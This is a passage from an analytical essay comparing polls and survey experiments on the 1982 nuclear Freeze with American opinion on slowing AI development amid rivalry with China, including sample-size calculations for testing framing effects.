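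If the risk article had no effect, a difference this large would appear in about 1.5 percent of experiments. That would be fairly convincing from a single comparison, but the researchers compared three articles on two statements, and each of the six comparisons could produce a false alarm. Elsewhere in the survey they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With six tests, the threshold is about 0.8 percent. The difference just meets it in the raw counts but misses it when the answers are weighted to match the adult population.

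The common humanity article is another reason for doubt. It contained the same paragraph about accidents, yet its readers supported military AI as much as the control group did, so the paragraph was not enough by itself to reduce support. Perhaps Musk's mention of a world war reduced it, or Hawking's hopeful ending offset the warning. The risk group may also have happened to include more people who already disliked military AI.

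### Supporting both an arms build-up and cooperation

People who wanted more military AI were almost as likely as anyone else to want cooperation with China. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, where 0 means that one answer does not help predict the other and −1 means that support for one statement always goes with opposition to the other. Even the most negative correlation, among readers of the risk article, was only −0.12.

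Zhang and Dafoe also report that 29 percent of those who wanted cooperation agreed with more military investment. That is hard to reconcile with such a weak correlation between the two answers. Nearly half the sample agreed with more investment, so if the answers were unrelated, nearly half of those who wanted cooperation should have agreed too. The 29 percent makes more sense as a share of all respondents.

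The weak correlation matters for how campaigners argue, because a message that makes people keener to compete need not make them less willing to cooperate. Zhang and Dafoe instead suggested testing op-eds or videos that explain how military investment would make cooperation less likely. Respondents who accepted that explanation would have to choose between the two, as they do in a trade-off question. But some respondents may already have believed that a stronger United States would get a better deal from China, which would have given them good reason to agree with both statements.

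### Weapons that an adversary is already building

Messages about a rival may have more effect when people are judging a weapon. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Most respondents opposed them, including most military personnel (Carpenter 2016, *How not to measure the public conscience*).

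Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested how firm that opposition was. One group answered a plain question, and others first read about circumstances in which the weapons might be useful, such as when they would protect American troops or were more effective than the alternatives. Support was higher when the weapons seemed more necessary. The respondents were a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit, not a random selection of the public), but the group that got the plain question opposed the weapons, as Carpenter's respondents had.

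Horowitz also said that moral qualms "go away" when adversaries are already developing and deploying autonomous weapons, according to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News. The article gives no percentages, so it's unclear whether he meant that opposition vanished or only weakened. Someone who wants the United States to match its adversaries' weapons could still support a treaty that bans them for everyone.

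Carpenter objected that Horowitz had used only hypothetical cases favourable to autonomous weapons. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others, but he agreed that none had read that they were worse. The public already opposed the weapons, so he had wanted to see whether good news about them could reduce that opposition. He expected bad news to increase it.

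I think that is a fair defence of an experiment on whether opinion can move. But the same choice would be a problem in an experiment on AI restraint. If the experiment included only a sentence about China taking the lead, it could show how far support falls when people expect China to get ahead, but not how far it rises when they expect China to stop too.

Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a more recent experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The researchers told some respondents that the opponent was a terrorist group and others that it was an aggressive state. Earlier experiments had often used terrorists, which may have made approval look higher than it would be in a war between countries. This matters for AI polls because "foreign adversaries" can bring to mind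 either a government in Beijing or a group of hackers.

### Messages against the nuclear ban treaty

The closest nuclear parallel to an experiment on restraint concerns the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. No country with nuclear weapons has joined it. If the United States joined, it would give up its arsenal while Russia and China remained free to keep theirs.

*Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) tested how arguments against the treaty affected American opinion of it. Some respondents read official US criticism of the treaty, and others got group cues, which are statements about what other people think. Both could turn people against the treaty. The most effective messages were official criticisms that cited security or the treaty's weaknesses as an institution.

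The messages had little effect on people's opposition to nuclear weapons themselves, so respondents could come to oppose this treaty without viewing the weapons it would ban more favorably. Similarly, if a sentence about China reduced support for a two-year halt, people might still be just as worried about AI and just as supportive of some other limit. An experiment could check this by asking about both the halt and the danger of AI.

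The experiment shows that official security arguments can reduce support for restraint, but not how much of the reduction comes from fear of a rival. Not every security argument is based on a prediction that a particular rival will gain. Some are based on the claim that nuclear weapons deter attacks, which would be a reason to keep them whatever other countries did.

Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, repeated and extended the original analysis to see how well the findings held up. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons replied in *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. They restated their main finding, that opposing messages significantly weaken support for the treaty even though most Americans want to eliminate nuclear weapons.

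### What the AI experiments of 2025 and 2026 vary

Few recent experiments test the argument about China directly. No large experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly varied whether people saw a mention of China and then asked them about regulating, slowing or pausing AI. The closest is a study of what kind of regulation people want.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 Americans. They ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of invented proposals whose features vary at random. This shows how much each feature changes the chance that people pick a proposal. Here the proposals

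- put either innovation or safety first,
- left the rules to either governments or companies, and
- applied either nationally or internationally.

Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first (roughly 56 percent against 44 percent). The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. It did not clearly differ between the political left and right, but it was weaker among people with high education, high incomes and professional jobs.

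People also preferred international rules to national ones, though by only about a quarter as much. Americans had no clear preference between the two, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are less willing to accept international rules because of their countries' competitive positions. This explanation is possible, but the study compared only seven countries, which differ in many other ways.

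The American result is relevant to the binding clause because international rules could restrain China as well as the United States. If Americans objected to AI rules mainly because China could ignore them, they should have preferred international rules to national ones. But the proposals didn't say that China would take part, and "international" may have made some Americans think of foreigners writing their laws. Stating that China must follow the same rules might win more support. Respondents in the seven countries preferred international rules most clearly for military AI, where another country's choices affect them most directly.

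Other large experiments on AI opinion have dealt with the economy. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) recruited 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to study why AI had not become a strongly polarising political issue, and examined what people knew and believed about its economic effects. In June 2026, the registered experiment *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* randomly varied which of three videos people saw and what they learned about capital, and its outcomes included support for AI regulation. A sample the size of either study's would be large enough for a good test of the argument about China.

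Heinrich and Witko found in 2024 that describing how AI could replace workers increased support for regulating AI among people who knew more about technology, according to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025). A message about China might also affect mainly one group.

A survey experiment from May 2024 gives a rough idea of how much a full article can change opinion. About 3,000 Americans read a definition of AI, and some then read a mock news article of roughly 400 words about either its benefits or its risks. Neither article was about a race with China. The risk article raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, while the benefits article made no clear difference. That increase is 3.5 percent of the scale's length, slightly less than the nearly 5 percent shift produced by the risk article in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment.

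The article on risks reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points, much more than it changed views on regulation. This may be because many people already wanted regulation.

The researchers dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so its impatient members stayed in. The comparison is therefore no longer purely random, because the remaining article readers are more patient on average than the control group, and patience may be related to views on AI.

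Shorter messages tend to have smaller effects. In an earlier experiment, 58 percent of people who saw no message supported developing AI, compared with 59 percent after a hopeful sentence and 55 percent after an alarming one. A clause mentioning a rival is usually about as long as those sentences, but it could have a larger effect because it can change what people expect a policy to do, whereas a general sentence about AI's dangers gives people little information about any policy.

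None of these effects is close to the 16-point fall in the May 2024 poll in which respondents answered the same question about limits on AI before and after a warning about China. But the experiments covered different policies and used different messages, so they can't show how much of that fall the warning itself caused.

### How many people an experiment needs

Suppose about half of Americans support the hypothetical law to halt AI training for two years. A researcher wants to know whether adding a sentence about China lowers support by 5 points.

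Researchers usually treat a difference as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time. They also want a good chance of detecting an effect that exists, which is called power, and they commonly aim for 80 percent. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who support the law in the two groups and d is the difference between them. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. With support near 50 percent, each p(1 − p) is about 0.25, so the calculation is 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.05², or about 1,570 people per group.

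With groups of that size, the margin of error on the difference is 3.5 points. If the true effect is 5 points, the measured effect will exceed that margin in about 80 percent of samples. A margin of 5 points would be too wide, because the measured effect would fall below it in half of all samples.

Detecting a change of 2.5 points takes about 6,280 people per group, four times as many as a change of 5 points, while detecting a change of 10 points takes fewer than 400. With about 500 people per group, the 2018 experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of roughly 9 points in the share who agreed with cooperation. If the nationalist article had lowered that share by 5 points, the experiment would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting it.

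In two online experiments with 39 and 40 Americans, messages about AI and international trust, including a story about a Chinese breakthrough, had no significant effect on support for cooperation. These samples are too small to settle whether such messages change support. With 20 people in each of two groups, the effect on a yes-or-no question would have to be about 44 percentage points for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

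Comparing parties also requires a large sample. If half the sample are Republicans and half are Democrats, a researcher needs about 6,280 people for each wording to test whether the sentence changes support by 5 points more among Republicans than among Democrats. She needs this many because she must measure the effect in each party and then compare the two, and each party supplies only half the sample.

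### Separating China from the loss

The gain clause both mentions China and predicts a loss. A researcher can separate the two by writing four versions: one that does both, one that only mentions China, one that only predicts a loss, and one that does neither.

| Version | Sentence added before the question |
|---|---|
| Neither | "Companies are developing advanced AI." |
| China only | "Companies in the United States and China are developing advanced AI." |
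| Loss only | "Suppose that another country would take the lead in AI if American companies stopped." |
| China and loss | "Suppose that China would take the lead in AI if American companies stopped." |

Every respondent then answers the same question about the two-year law. That question and all earlier ones in the survey must not mention China, or the "neither" group would lose its purpose.

Suppose support is 60 percent with no mention of China or of losing the lead, 58 percent with China only, 50 percent with the loss only and 47 percent with both. Mentioning China then lowers support by 2 or 3 points, and mentioning the loss lowers it by 10 or 11. A campaigner for the law would learn that mentioning China does little harm, but that she needs to answer the claim that America would fall behind. If the figures were 60, 50, 58 and 47 percent instead, feelings about China would matter more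 than losing the lead.

Many people who read the "loss only" version will assume that the other country is China, so the experiment would underestimate how much naming China matters when a loss is involved. The researcher could ask participants at the end which country they had in mind.

With 1,570 people for each version, the experiment needs 6,280 in total. Half that is enough if stating the loss has about the same effect whether or not the sentence mentions China. The researcher can then combine the two versions that state a loss and compare them with the two that don't, which takes only 785 people per version to detect a 5-point effect. But checking whether the loss matters more when China gains would take about 3,140 people per version, because that again means comparing two effects.

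The starting level of support also somewhat affects the sample size needed. In a 2023 survey, 71 percent of Americans agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", according to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024). Detecting a fall from 71 to 66 percent takes about 1,350 people per group. Starting at 71 percent reduces the sample needed, but researchers should choose the policy they care about rather than the one that needs the smallest sample.

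A fifth version could state that a treaty would make China stop for the same two years. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, which suggests that they might respond to this version. The tests did not assign the treaty at random, so they can't show whether mentioning it changed these men's views. If one in six respondents were a conservative man, the researcher would need about 9,400 people for each version to detect a 5-point effect among conservative men, so it would be cheaper to recruit extra conservative men than to enlarge the whole sample.

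## Whether support fell when leaders made the argument in public

People in polls and experiments usually hear the argument that restraint would help a rival only once, and they hear no reply. In 1982 Americans heard their president make this argument for months, while the Freeze campaign responded with marches, television advertisements and ballot measures. If the argument can turn people against restraint in ordinary politics, support for the Freeze should have fallen that year.

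### Reagan's case against the Freeze

Reagan used his first evening news conference, on 31 March 1982, to answer the Freeze campaign on prime-time television. TIME reports that he said the Soviets had "a definite margin of superiority" and called a freeze disadvantageous and "even dangerous" while they held that lead. He said the Soviets could absorb an American retaliatory blow and strike again. He also argued that a freeze would hinder negotiations.

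A reporter asked whether he still thought, as he had said earlier, that the Soviet leaders made a virtue of lying and cheating. He answered that they hadn't changed their habits, according to a New York Times story that the Congressional Research Service reprinted. Viewers therefore heard that the Soviets would gain from a freeze, and had reason to think the Soviets would cheat on one.

The administration softened the claim of superiority within a day. Richard Burt of the State Department told CBS that the president had actually said that the Soviets "have the momentum" and that the trends were worrying. Reagan also did not reject the word "freeze". He backed a resolution by Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner for a freeze after cuts, which had 61 sponsors in the Senate, compared with 20 for the immediate freeze. On 5 August the House voted 204 to 202 for a freeze after cuts rather than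 an immediate one (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

In the autumn Reagan criticised the movement itself. On 4 October he said that it was inspired by people who wanted "the weakening of America" and were manipulating many honest and sincere supporters. The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal* quotes his reply when a reporter asked for evidence at a news conference on 12 November. He said that there was plenty, and that foreign agents had helped to instigate the big demonstration in New York. He linked this to his earlier argument by saying that the Soviet Union saw an advantage in a peace movement built around a freeze, "since they are out ahead".

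Randall Forsberg answered that Reagan's main source seemed to be a Reader's Digest article. It suggested that the freeze campaign had followed a 1981 speech by the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, but she had published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" the year before. Two Soviet visitors who spoke publicly at the campaign's 1981 conference were unenthusiastic about a freeze and urged the United States to ratify SALT II instead. If Forsberg was right, the Soviets did not at first see the advantage in a freeze that Reagan described.

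### Support stayed near 70 percent

Gallup had been asking about a freeze for 15 months when Andrew Kohut appeared on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report in late October 1982. He said the idea "had immediate success and there hasn't been much change". Those 15 months include about eight before Reagan's March 1982 news conference and seven after it. Kohut gave no monthly figures. Two polls of 1,500 people can differ by about 3 points by chance, so he could have missed a small fall in support, but not one close to the 42-point drop in the Times/CBS poll.

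The other national polls on the Freeze, all from after the March news conference, tell the same story.

| Poll | Freeze described as | Support |
|---|---|---|
| AP/NBC, April 1982 | Bilateral and verifiable | 74% |
| Times/CBS, May 1982 | Both arsenals at present levels | 72% |
| Gallup, October 1982 | Mutual and verifiable | Close to 70% |
| Gallup, May 1983 | Immediate and verifiable, by both countries | About 72% |

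The question wording varied slightly between polls, so the small differences between the figures mean little. Only the May 1983 poll was taken after all of Reagan's accusations about manipulation, and it shows no fall in support.

Election results also showed support for a nuclear freeze. On 2 November 1982, freeze measures passed in eight of the nine states that voted on them. New Jersey's won in every county. In 1982 as a whole, according to Macmillan, the question was put to 30 percent of American voters, in ten states and 37 cities and counties.

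These voters had months to hear the other side. Opponents had planned to show a 25-minute film featuring Defense Secretary Weinberger in 40 states before the election. Television stations in six areas had not agreed to sell time for a commercial attacking politicians who opposed the Freeze. But we can't infer from the results how the whole country would have voted, because campaigners presumably concentrated on places where they expected to win. John Isaacs, who worked for two pro-freeze groups, also expected supporters to turn out in greater numbers. The Heritage Foundation thought many yes votes expressed only a general hope for less nuclear danger.

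Support held up against Reagan's argument even though it had collapsed in the Times/CBS poll. The pollsters had asked people to suppose that the Soviets would have an advantage, while Reagan had to convince them of it, and Roper's polls suggest that few changed their minds in the first weeks.

Some people may also have accepted Reagan's argument and still told pollsters they supported a freeze. By the autumn, politicians who had voted against an immediate freeze, such as John Rousselot, were saying they favoured a freeze too. Reagan said most people in the movement were "saying the same thing I'm saying", because they also wanted fewer weapons. A voter who agreed with both men could answer yes to a question about a mutual, verifiable freeze.

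The May 1983 Gallup poll gives this some support. Christianity Today reports that 43 percent of the general public approved of Reagan's handling of the nuclear arms situation and 34 percent disapproved. About 72 percent supported a freeze, so at least 15 percent must have both supported a freeze and approved of the president who opposed it. The steady figures therefore show that Reagan didn't make people reject the idea of a freeze, but they're weaker evidence that he failed to change which kind of freeze people wanted.

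### What changed after the election

Five weeks after the election, Yankelovich, Skelly & White interviewed 1,019 registered voters by telephone for TIME. Thirty-nine percent agreed that foreign Communists had "duped" the leaders of the freeze movement, a charge the magazine called totally unsupported. We don't know how many would have agreed before Reagan made the charge. But if support for a freeze was still around 70 percent, at least about a tenth of voters must have supported it while believing its leaders had been duped.

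The share who saw the movement as a genuine grass-roots drive fell from 38 percent in June to 32 percent in December. The drop was slightly larger than the 4.5-point margin TIME gives for comparing polls. In December, 54 percent thought the movement mostly involved people who had often taken part in protests.

Views of the American arsenal changed more. The share who said the country had enough nuclear weapons to protect itself fell from 71 percent in October to 59 percent in December. The share who thought the government could cut the defence budget without endangering national security fell from 66 to 56 percent.

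TIME credited Reagan with reshaping opinion on military matters, and he had recently argued for the MX missile on television. But support for producing the MX had dropped to 35 percent, from 45 percent in September 1981. Viewers may have agreed that the country needed more weapons but not that it needed the MX.

The October figure may also have been unusually high. That month, people in California and other states were seeing commercials that said both countries already had enough bombs. When the campaign and its commercials ended, some voters may have gone back to their earlier views. A poll from the spring or the previous year would show whether 71 or 59 percent was the normal level.

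Voters also trusted Reagan less by then. Between June and December, the share who said he often got his facts wrong rose from 61 to 69 percent. The share who had faith in his ability to deal effectively with the Soviet Union fell from 30 percent in October to 25 percent. More voters came to doubt that the country had enough weapons even as they lost confidence in Reagan, who was making that argument.

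TIME did not report how many people supported the Freeze itself. Gallup found support as high in May 1983 as it had been a year earlier, so if doubts about the arsenal had turned many people against the Freeze, the effect had disappeared by then.

### A less hostile public after 1982

Reagan made his argument when Americans were especially hostile to the Soviet Union. In the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey, people rate countries from plus 5 to minus 5. Smith reports in *Red in the Morning* that the share giving Russia the lowest score rose from about 23 percent in the mid-1970s to a peak of 45 percent in 1982, then fell to 27.5 percent in 1986. An argument about Soviet gains should have been most persuasive in 1982, yet support for the Freeze held.

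The later years are a poorer test, because friendlier feelings could have hidden any drop in support that the argument caused. In 1984, 71 percent of Americans wanted a major effort to reach nuclear agreements with the Soviets, up from 58 percent in 1975. That question covers any agreement, including the cuts Reagan said he wanted, so it doesn't measure support for the Freeze.

Other changes could also have reduced support for the Freeze. Stopping the arms race may have felt less urgent after 1982, when Americans' expectation of nuclear war peaked, according to Powell's thesis on nuclear fears in popular culture. In March 1983 Reagan also proposed a defence against missiles, which gave people who feared nuclear war something else to support.

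Reagan's military build-up may have weakened his argument that the United States was falling behind. In 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, over 60 percent of Americans wanted to spend more on defence. Support had halved by 1982 and reached 15 percent in 1985. Smith attributes the later part of this decline to a growing belief that spending had risen enough. The defence budget grew by nearly 40 percent after inflation between 1979 and 1985. The rise in concern about American defences that TIME found in December 1982 therefore doesn't seem to have lasted.

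### AI opinion up to the summer of 2026

Throughout 2025 and early 2026, Trump and his advisers argued that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China. Pollsters who repeated the same questions in that period found that people became more negative about AI and slightly more supportive of regulation.

The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked in April 2025 and March 2026 whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI. In a survey with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) repeated a question about whether AI does more harm than good. Fox News asked voters in 2023 and 2026 whether they were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

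*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) reports the most frequent measurements of support. Since April 2024, Jones, a sociologist, has used an automated system to ask 11 new people every day whether they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", and he converts their answers to a scale from −3 to +3. His pool of paid survey-takers isn't perfectly representative of the country, but the wording of the statement stays the same.

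| Repeated question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac) | 69%, April 2025 | 74%, March 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in education (Quinnipiac) | 54%, April 2025 | 64%, March 2026 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31%, 2025 | 39%, 2026 |
| Confident in federal regulation of AI (Fox News) | 39%, 2023 | 36%, 2026 |
| Average support for further AI development (Jones) | 0.99, spring 2024 | 0.46, May 2026 |

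Part of the change depends on the starting date. Jones estimates that support for developing AI rose until about 18 April 2025, then fell more than twice as fast as it had risen. Quinnipiac's first poll came out two days before that peak, so its comparison starts when opinion of AI was close to its most favorable. In Gallup's polls, 40 percent said AI did more harm than good in both 2023 and 2026, so there is no change if 2023 is the starting point.

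The fall of about half a point that Jones reports is still too large to be chance. He gives a margin of error of roughly 0.05 points for each monthly average, which looks too small for about 330 people. A margin of a quarter of a point on the difference between the two months is more realistic, and the fall is larger than that.

None of these questions mentions China or asks about a halt. Someone who wants the government to do more about AI might be thinking of fraud or fake videos, which it could tackle without slowing AI development. Still, the share saying the government was doing too little rose by 5 points, and it should have fallen if warnings about losing the race had made Americans wary of regulation in general.

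Support for regulation could have risen for reasons unrelated to the race with China. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) connects this wariness to fears about jobs, and one poll described by RealClearPolling found that more people worried most about electricity costs (29 percent) than about job losses (21 percent). Warnings about China may have reduced support by a few points while these worries raised it by more.

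### Two messages in one weekend

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a coordinated slowdown so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

Trump replied the next day at a golf tournament in Ireland. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also accused unnamed "negative forces" of "bringing up things that won't happen". Like Reagan, he combined a warning about the rival with an attack on the people raising the alarm. He accepted that there could be some guardrails, as Reagan had accepted some kind of freeze.

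Polls taken soon afterwards show no jump in support for faster AI development. In *Trump and AI*, a survey of likely voters on 15 and 16 September, 73 percent of Republicans said they prioritised safety over innovation, compared with 80 percent of Democrats. Only 40 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy and 42 percent weren't sure, although 77 percent approved of his performance as president. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) described growing worry about AI after a poll on 18–21 September.

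To find out whether Trump's reply changed anything, we need the same question asked before and after it. Pollsters most often ask whether AI is moving too fast, but they word the question differently. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) reported that 71 percent thought so in early May. Three weeks later, YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) reported 65 percent. The apparent fall comes from people who gave no opinion, who made up about 12 percent of the later sample and none of the earlier one. Without them, the later figure is 74 percent.

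Comparisons between firms are even less reliable and can support opposite claims about Trump's effect. On 16 September, Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported a poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. Comparing that with YouGov's 71 percent could suggest that Trump had caused a collapse in support, while comparing the 59 percent in a January Fox News poll with the 64 percent that the Associated Press and NORC found in late September could suggest that he had caused a backlash.

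The gap between the parties is better evidence. In YouGov's two May polls, Democrats were 9 and then 5 points more likely than Republicans to say AI was moving too fast. In the September AP-NORC poll, the gap was 22 points. The Republican figure was 54 percent, compared with 68 and 66 percent in the May polls, while the Democratic figure was almost the same. We would expect this pattern if Republicans had listened to Trump. But this again compares polls from different firms, and the gap could have opened at any time during the summer.

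Republicans may also have followed their party rather than the argument about China. In Jones's data, they became more supportive of AI development than Democrats in December 2024, a month after Trump won the election. Jones suggests that people may be more willing to support powerful technologies when their own party is in government.

Even a perfect pair of polls, with the same question on 11 and 14 September, would measure only a total:

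change in support = effect of the call for a slowdown + effect of Trump's reply + effect of AI incidents + effect of other news.

Suppose support for a slowdown rose by 5 points. The executives could have raised it by 8 and news of AI systems misbehaving by 3, while Trump lowered it by 6. That would mean an argument about China is powerful but met stronger opposition. The same 5-point rise could also have come entirely from the news of misbehavior, with neither the executives nor Trump having any effect, which would mean the argument about China does nothing.

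Pollsters can't use timing to separate the messages' effects either, because the messages came a day apart and many people will have heard both in the same news report. To detect a 5-point effect of each, a pollster would have needed about 1,570 interviews in each of three periods, which were before Amodei spoke, the hours between then and Trump's reply, and after the reply. Jones's survey interviews 11 people a day, so it would need nearly five months to complete the interviews for one period.

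Interviewing the same people again would help a little. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, found in February and March that 65 percent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. It re-interviewed 93 percent of that sample in June and July, according to its record of the second round. If it interviewed them again after September, it could see who had changed their minds and ask which messages they remembered. But people who remember Trump's reply probably follow politics more closely than those who don't, and may have changed their minds for other reasons.

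An experiment could still assign the two messages at random, but it would no longer have a group that had never heard them. Someone who already knows Trump's view may not react when a researcher repeats it, even if first hearing it in September changed her mind.

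## What a swing between two wordings reveals

In the 1982 Times/CBS poll, support for a nuclear freeze fell from 72 to 30 percent when the question supposed that the Soviets would have an advantage. Three explanations are plausible for the 42 percent who apparently said yes and then changed their answer, and they lead to different predictions about what these people would do next.

People whose answers change with the wording may have a stable conditional preference, meaning that they already wanted a freeze before the pollster called, provided it didn't put the United States at a disadvantage. The Heritage Foundation saw the public this way, and added that Americans had consistently opposed agreements that relied on the Soviets to police themselves. People with a conditional preference should give the same two answers next month, and in either order. An argument about the balance of forces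 will change their answers only if it changes their minds about who would gain from a freeze.

Or they may have weak opinions. Someone who has never thought about a freeze says yes when she hears that both countries would stop, because that sounds fair, then says no when she hears about a Soviet advantage, because that sounds dangerous. If the interviewer then mentioned the cost of missiles, she might say yes again, even though cost has nothing to do with who is ahead. Her answer follows the last argument she heard, so it should depend on the order of the questions and vary from month to month.

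It is also possible that respondents accepted the premise only for the sake of answering. They could have rejected the freeze the interviewer described, which gave the Soviets an advantage, while still believing that the actual Freeze would leave the two sides equal. If so, support should return to 72 percent when the pollster drops the condition, and the 30 percent does not measure how many people expected the Soviets to gain.

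People can accept a premise for the sake of answering and still have a conditional preference, since someone can insist on equality and think the Freeze provides it. Weak opinions would be a more serious problem for anyone quoting the polls. If people's opinions were weak, neither the 72 percent nor the 30 percent would describe a view they held before the interview.

### Steady totals and superficial support

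Hogan comes close to the weak-opinion explanation in *The Nuclear Freeze Campaign*, his 1994 study of the movement's rhetoric. He argues that the campaign's methods attracted sympathetic television coverage but won only shallow, short-lived public support, and that the same methods doomed it in Congress. Hogan, who had reviewed the Freeze polls with Ted Smith in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1991, also describes a wide gap between what the public thought and accounts of it.

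Gallup's figures, which stayed near 70 percent until at least May 1983, are hard to reconcile with the claim that support was "short-lived." But lasting support can still be shallow. If 45 percent of people firmly support a freeze, 5 percent firmly oppose it, and the other half choose yes or no at random with equal odds each time they are polled, every poll will find about 70 percent support, even though half the public has no opinion.

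The same problem limits what we can learn from the largest review of the polls. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, compared more than 500 surveys from 1938 to 1988 with government decisions on four arms-control initiatives, from the international control of atomic energy to SALT II. He concluded that opinion on arms control was "relatively stable, not volatile", contrary to the main theories in his field. He also found no evidence that views spread from politicians and experts to the wider public. People responded to events in the news and were fairly resistant to pressure from policymakers, which fits Reagan's failure to reduce support for a freeze.

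Random answering can't explain the 42-point swing, though, because people answering at random would ignore the added clause. The people who changed their answers must have been listening. If they had weak opinions, they based each answer on what the interviewer had just said. Such people would also produce steady totals for years, as long as pollsters kept asking the question the same way.

Many Americans had little information on which to base an opinion. Graham found that public awareness of nuclear issues was extremely high but detailed knowledge was extremely low, and that about twice as many people knew and cared about the weapons as about negotiations to limit them. He estimated that between 25 and 40 percent of the public followed such issues attentively. Even so, he thought the general public could make subtle distinctions on complex foreign policy questions.

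More recent polls show the same mixture of ignorance and approval. In autumn 2023, Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf asked 1,000 American adults about New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons (*Americans support arms control talks with Russia and China*, 2024). Only 15 percent definitely knew what it dealt with, and about half had never heard of it. After the researchers explained its aims, 94 percent called it important for American security. In a YouGov poll of 1,000 registered voters just before the treaty expired in February 2026, 91 percent wanted a new agreement with Russia, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits*. The group, which campaigns to reduce nuclear dangers, helped to commission the poll. It acknowledges in *Risky Business* that few people knew the treaty was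 expiring.

Smetana and colleagues expect such poorly informed opinions to change easily when politicians and experts take sides, as they did over the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. They say opponents could exploit worries about cheating in particular, because cheating was the most common reason people gave against talks with either Russia or China. Graham concludes almost the opposite, that the public resists such pressure. Neither the 2023 survey nor Graham's historical totals can show who is right, because neither tracked whether individuals changed their opinions after hearing a politician's argument.

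People can have an opinion about what a treaty does without knowing its name. Someone who has wanted fewer nuclear weapons for thirty years may never have heard of New START. When she learns that it limits them and calls it important, she is applying a view she already held.

Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble also thought real views lay behind the apparent contradictions. *Public mood*, their 1984 article in Foreign Affairs, draws on opinion surveys to argue that Americans no longer saw the Soviets in black and white. Most people opposed communism but thought the United States could neither win nor survive a nuclear war. Yankelovich and Doble called the public's positive and negative views of the Soviets contradictory, took them as a sign of pragmatism, and judged the public ready for more far-reaching arms control. Zhang and Dafoe found a similar combination in *AI policy and U.S.-China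 relations*, where wanting more military AI barely predicted whether a person wanted to cooperate with China.

A Gallup question from May 1983 shows what such a combination could look like for the Freeze. Gallup asked which posed the bigger risk of war, a continued build-up by both sides or American nuclear inferiority. Christianity Today reports that more than half of evangelicals chose inferiority and 19 percent chose the build-up, while 31 percent of other Americans chose the build-up. Since 60 percent of evangelicals favoured a verifiable freeze, at least a tenth of evangelicals must have both favoured one and considered inferiority the greater danger. These people had good reason to say yes to the plain question and no to the one that mentioned a Soviet advantage, because the second combined a policy they liked with the outcome they considered more dangerous.

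How we explain the Freeze's failure also depends on whether the 72 or the 30 percent was the better guide to opinion. According to Graham, support of 70 to 79 percent makes the political system act and deters opponents from challenging the decision, while support below 50 percent rarely influences decision-makers. By that rule, the plain freeze, at 72 percent, should have become policy, and a freeze with a Soviet advantage, at 30 percent, should have had little influence. The government never adopted the Freeze, so either Graham's rule failed in this case or politicians expected support to fall once the debate turned to who was ahead.

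### What grouping the questions can show

Polls on Reagan's missile defence plan, the Strategic Defense Initiative or "Star Wars", looked even more contradictory than polls on the Freeze. *Public Attitudes Towards Active Defense* (Graham, 1986) collected 46 national surveys from May 1981 to November 1985. In some, a majority opposed a space-based defence, while in others as many as 75 percent supported building a defence against nuclear missiles.

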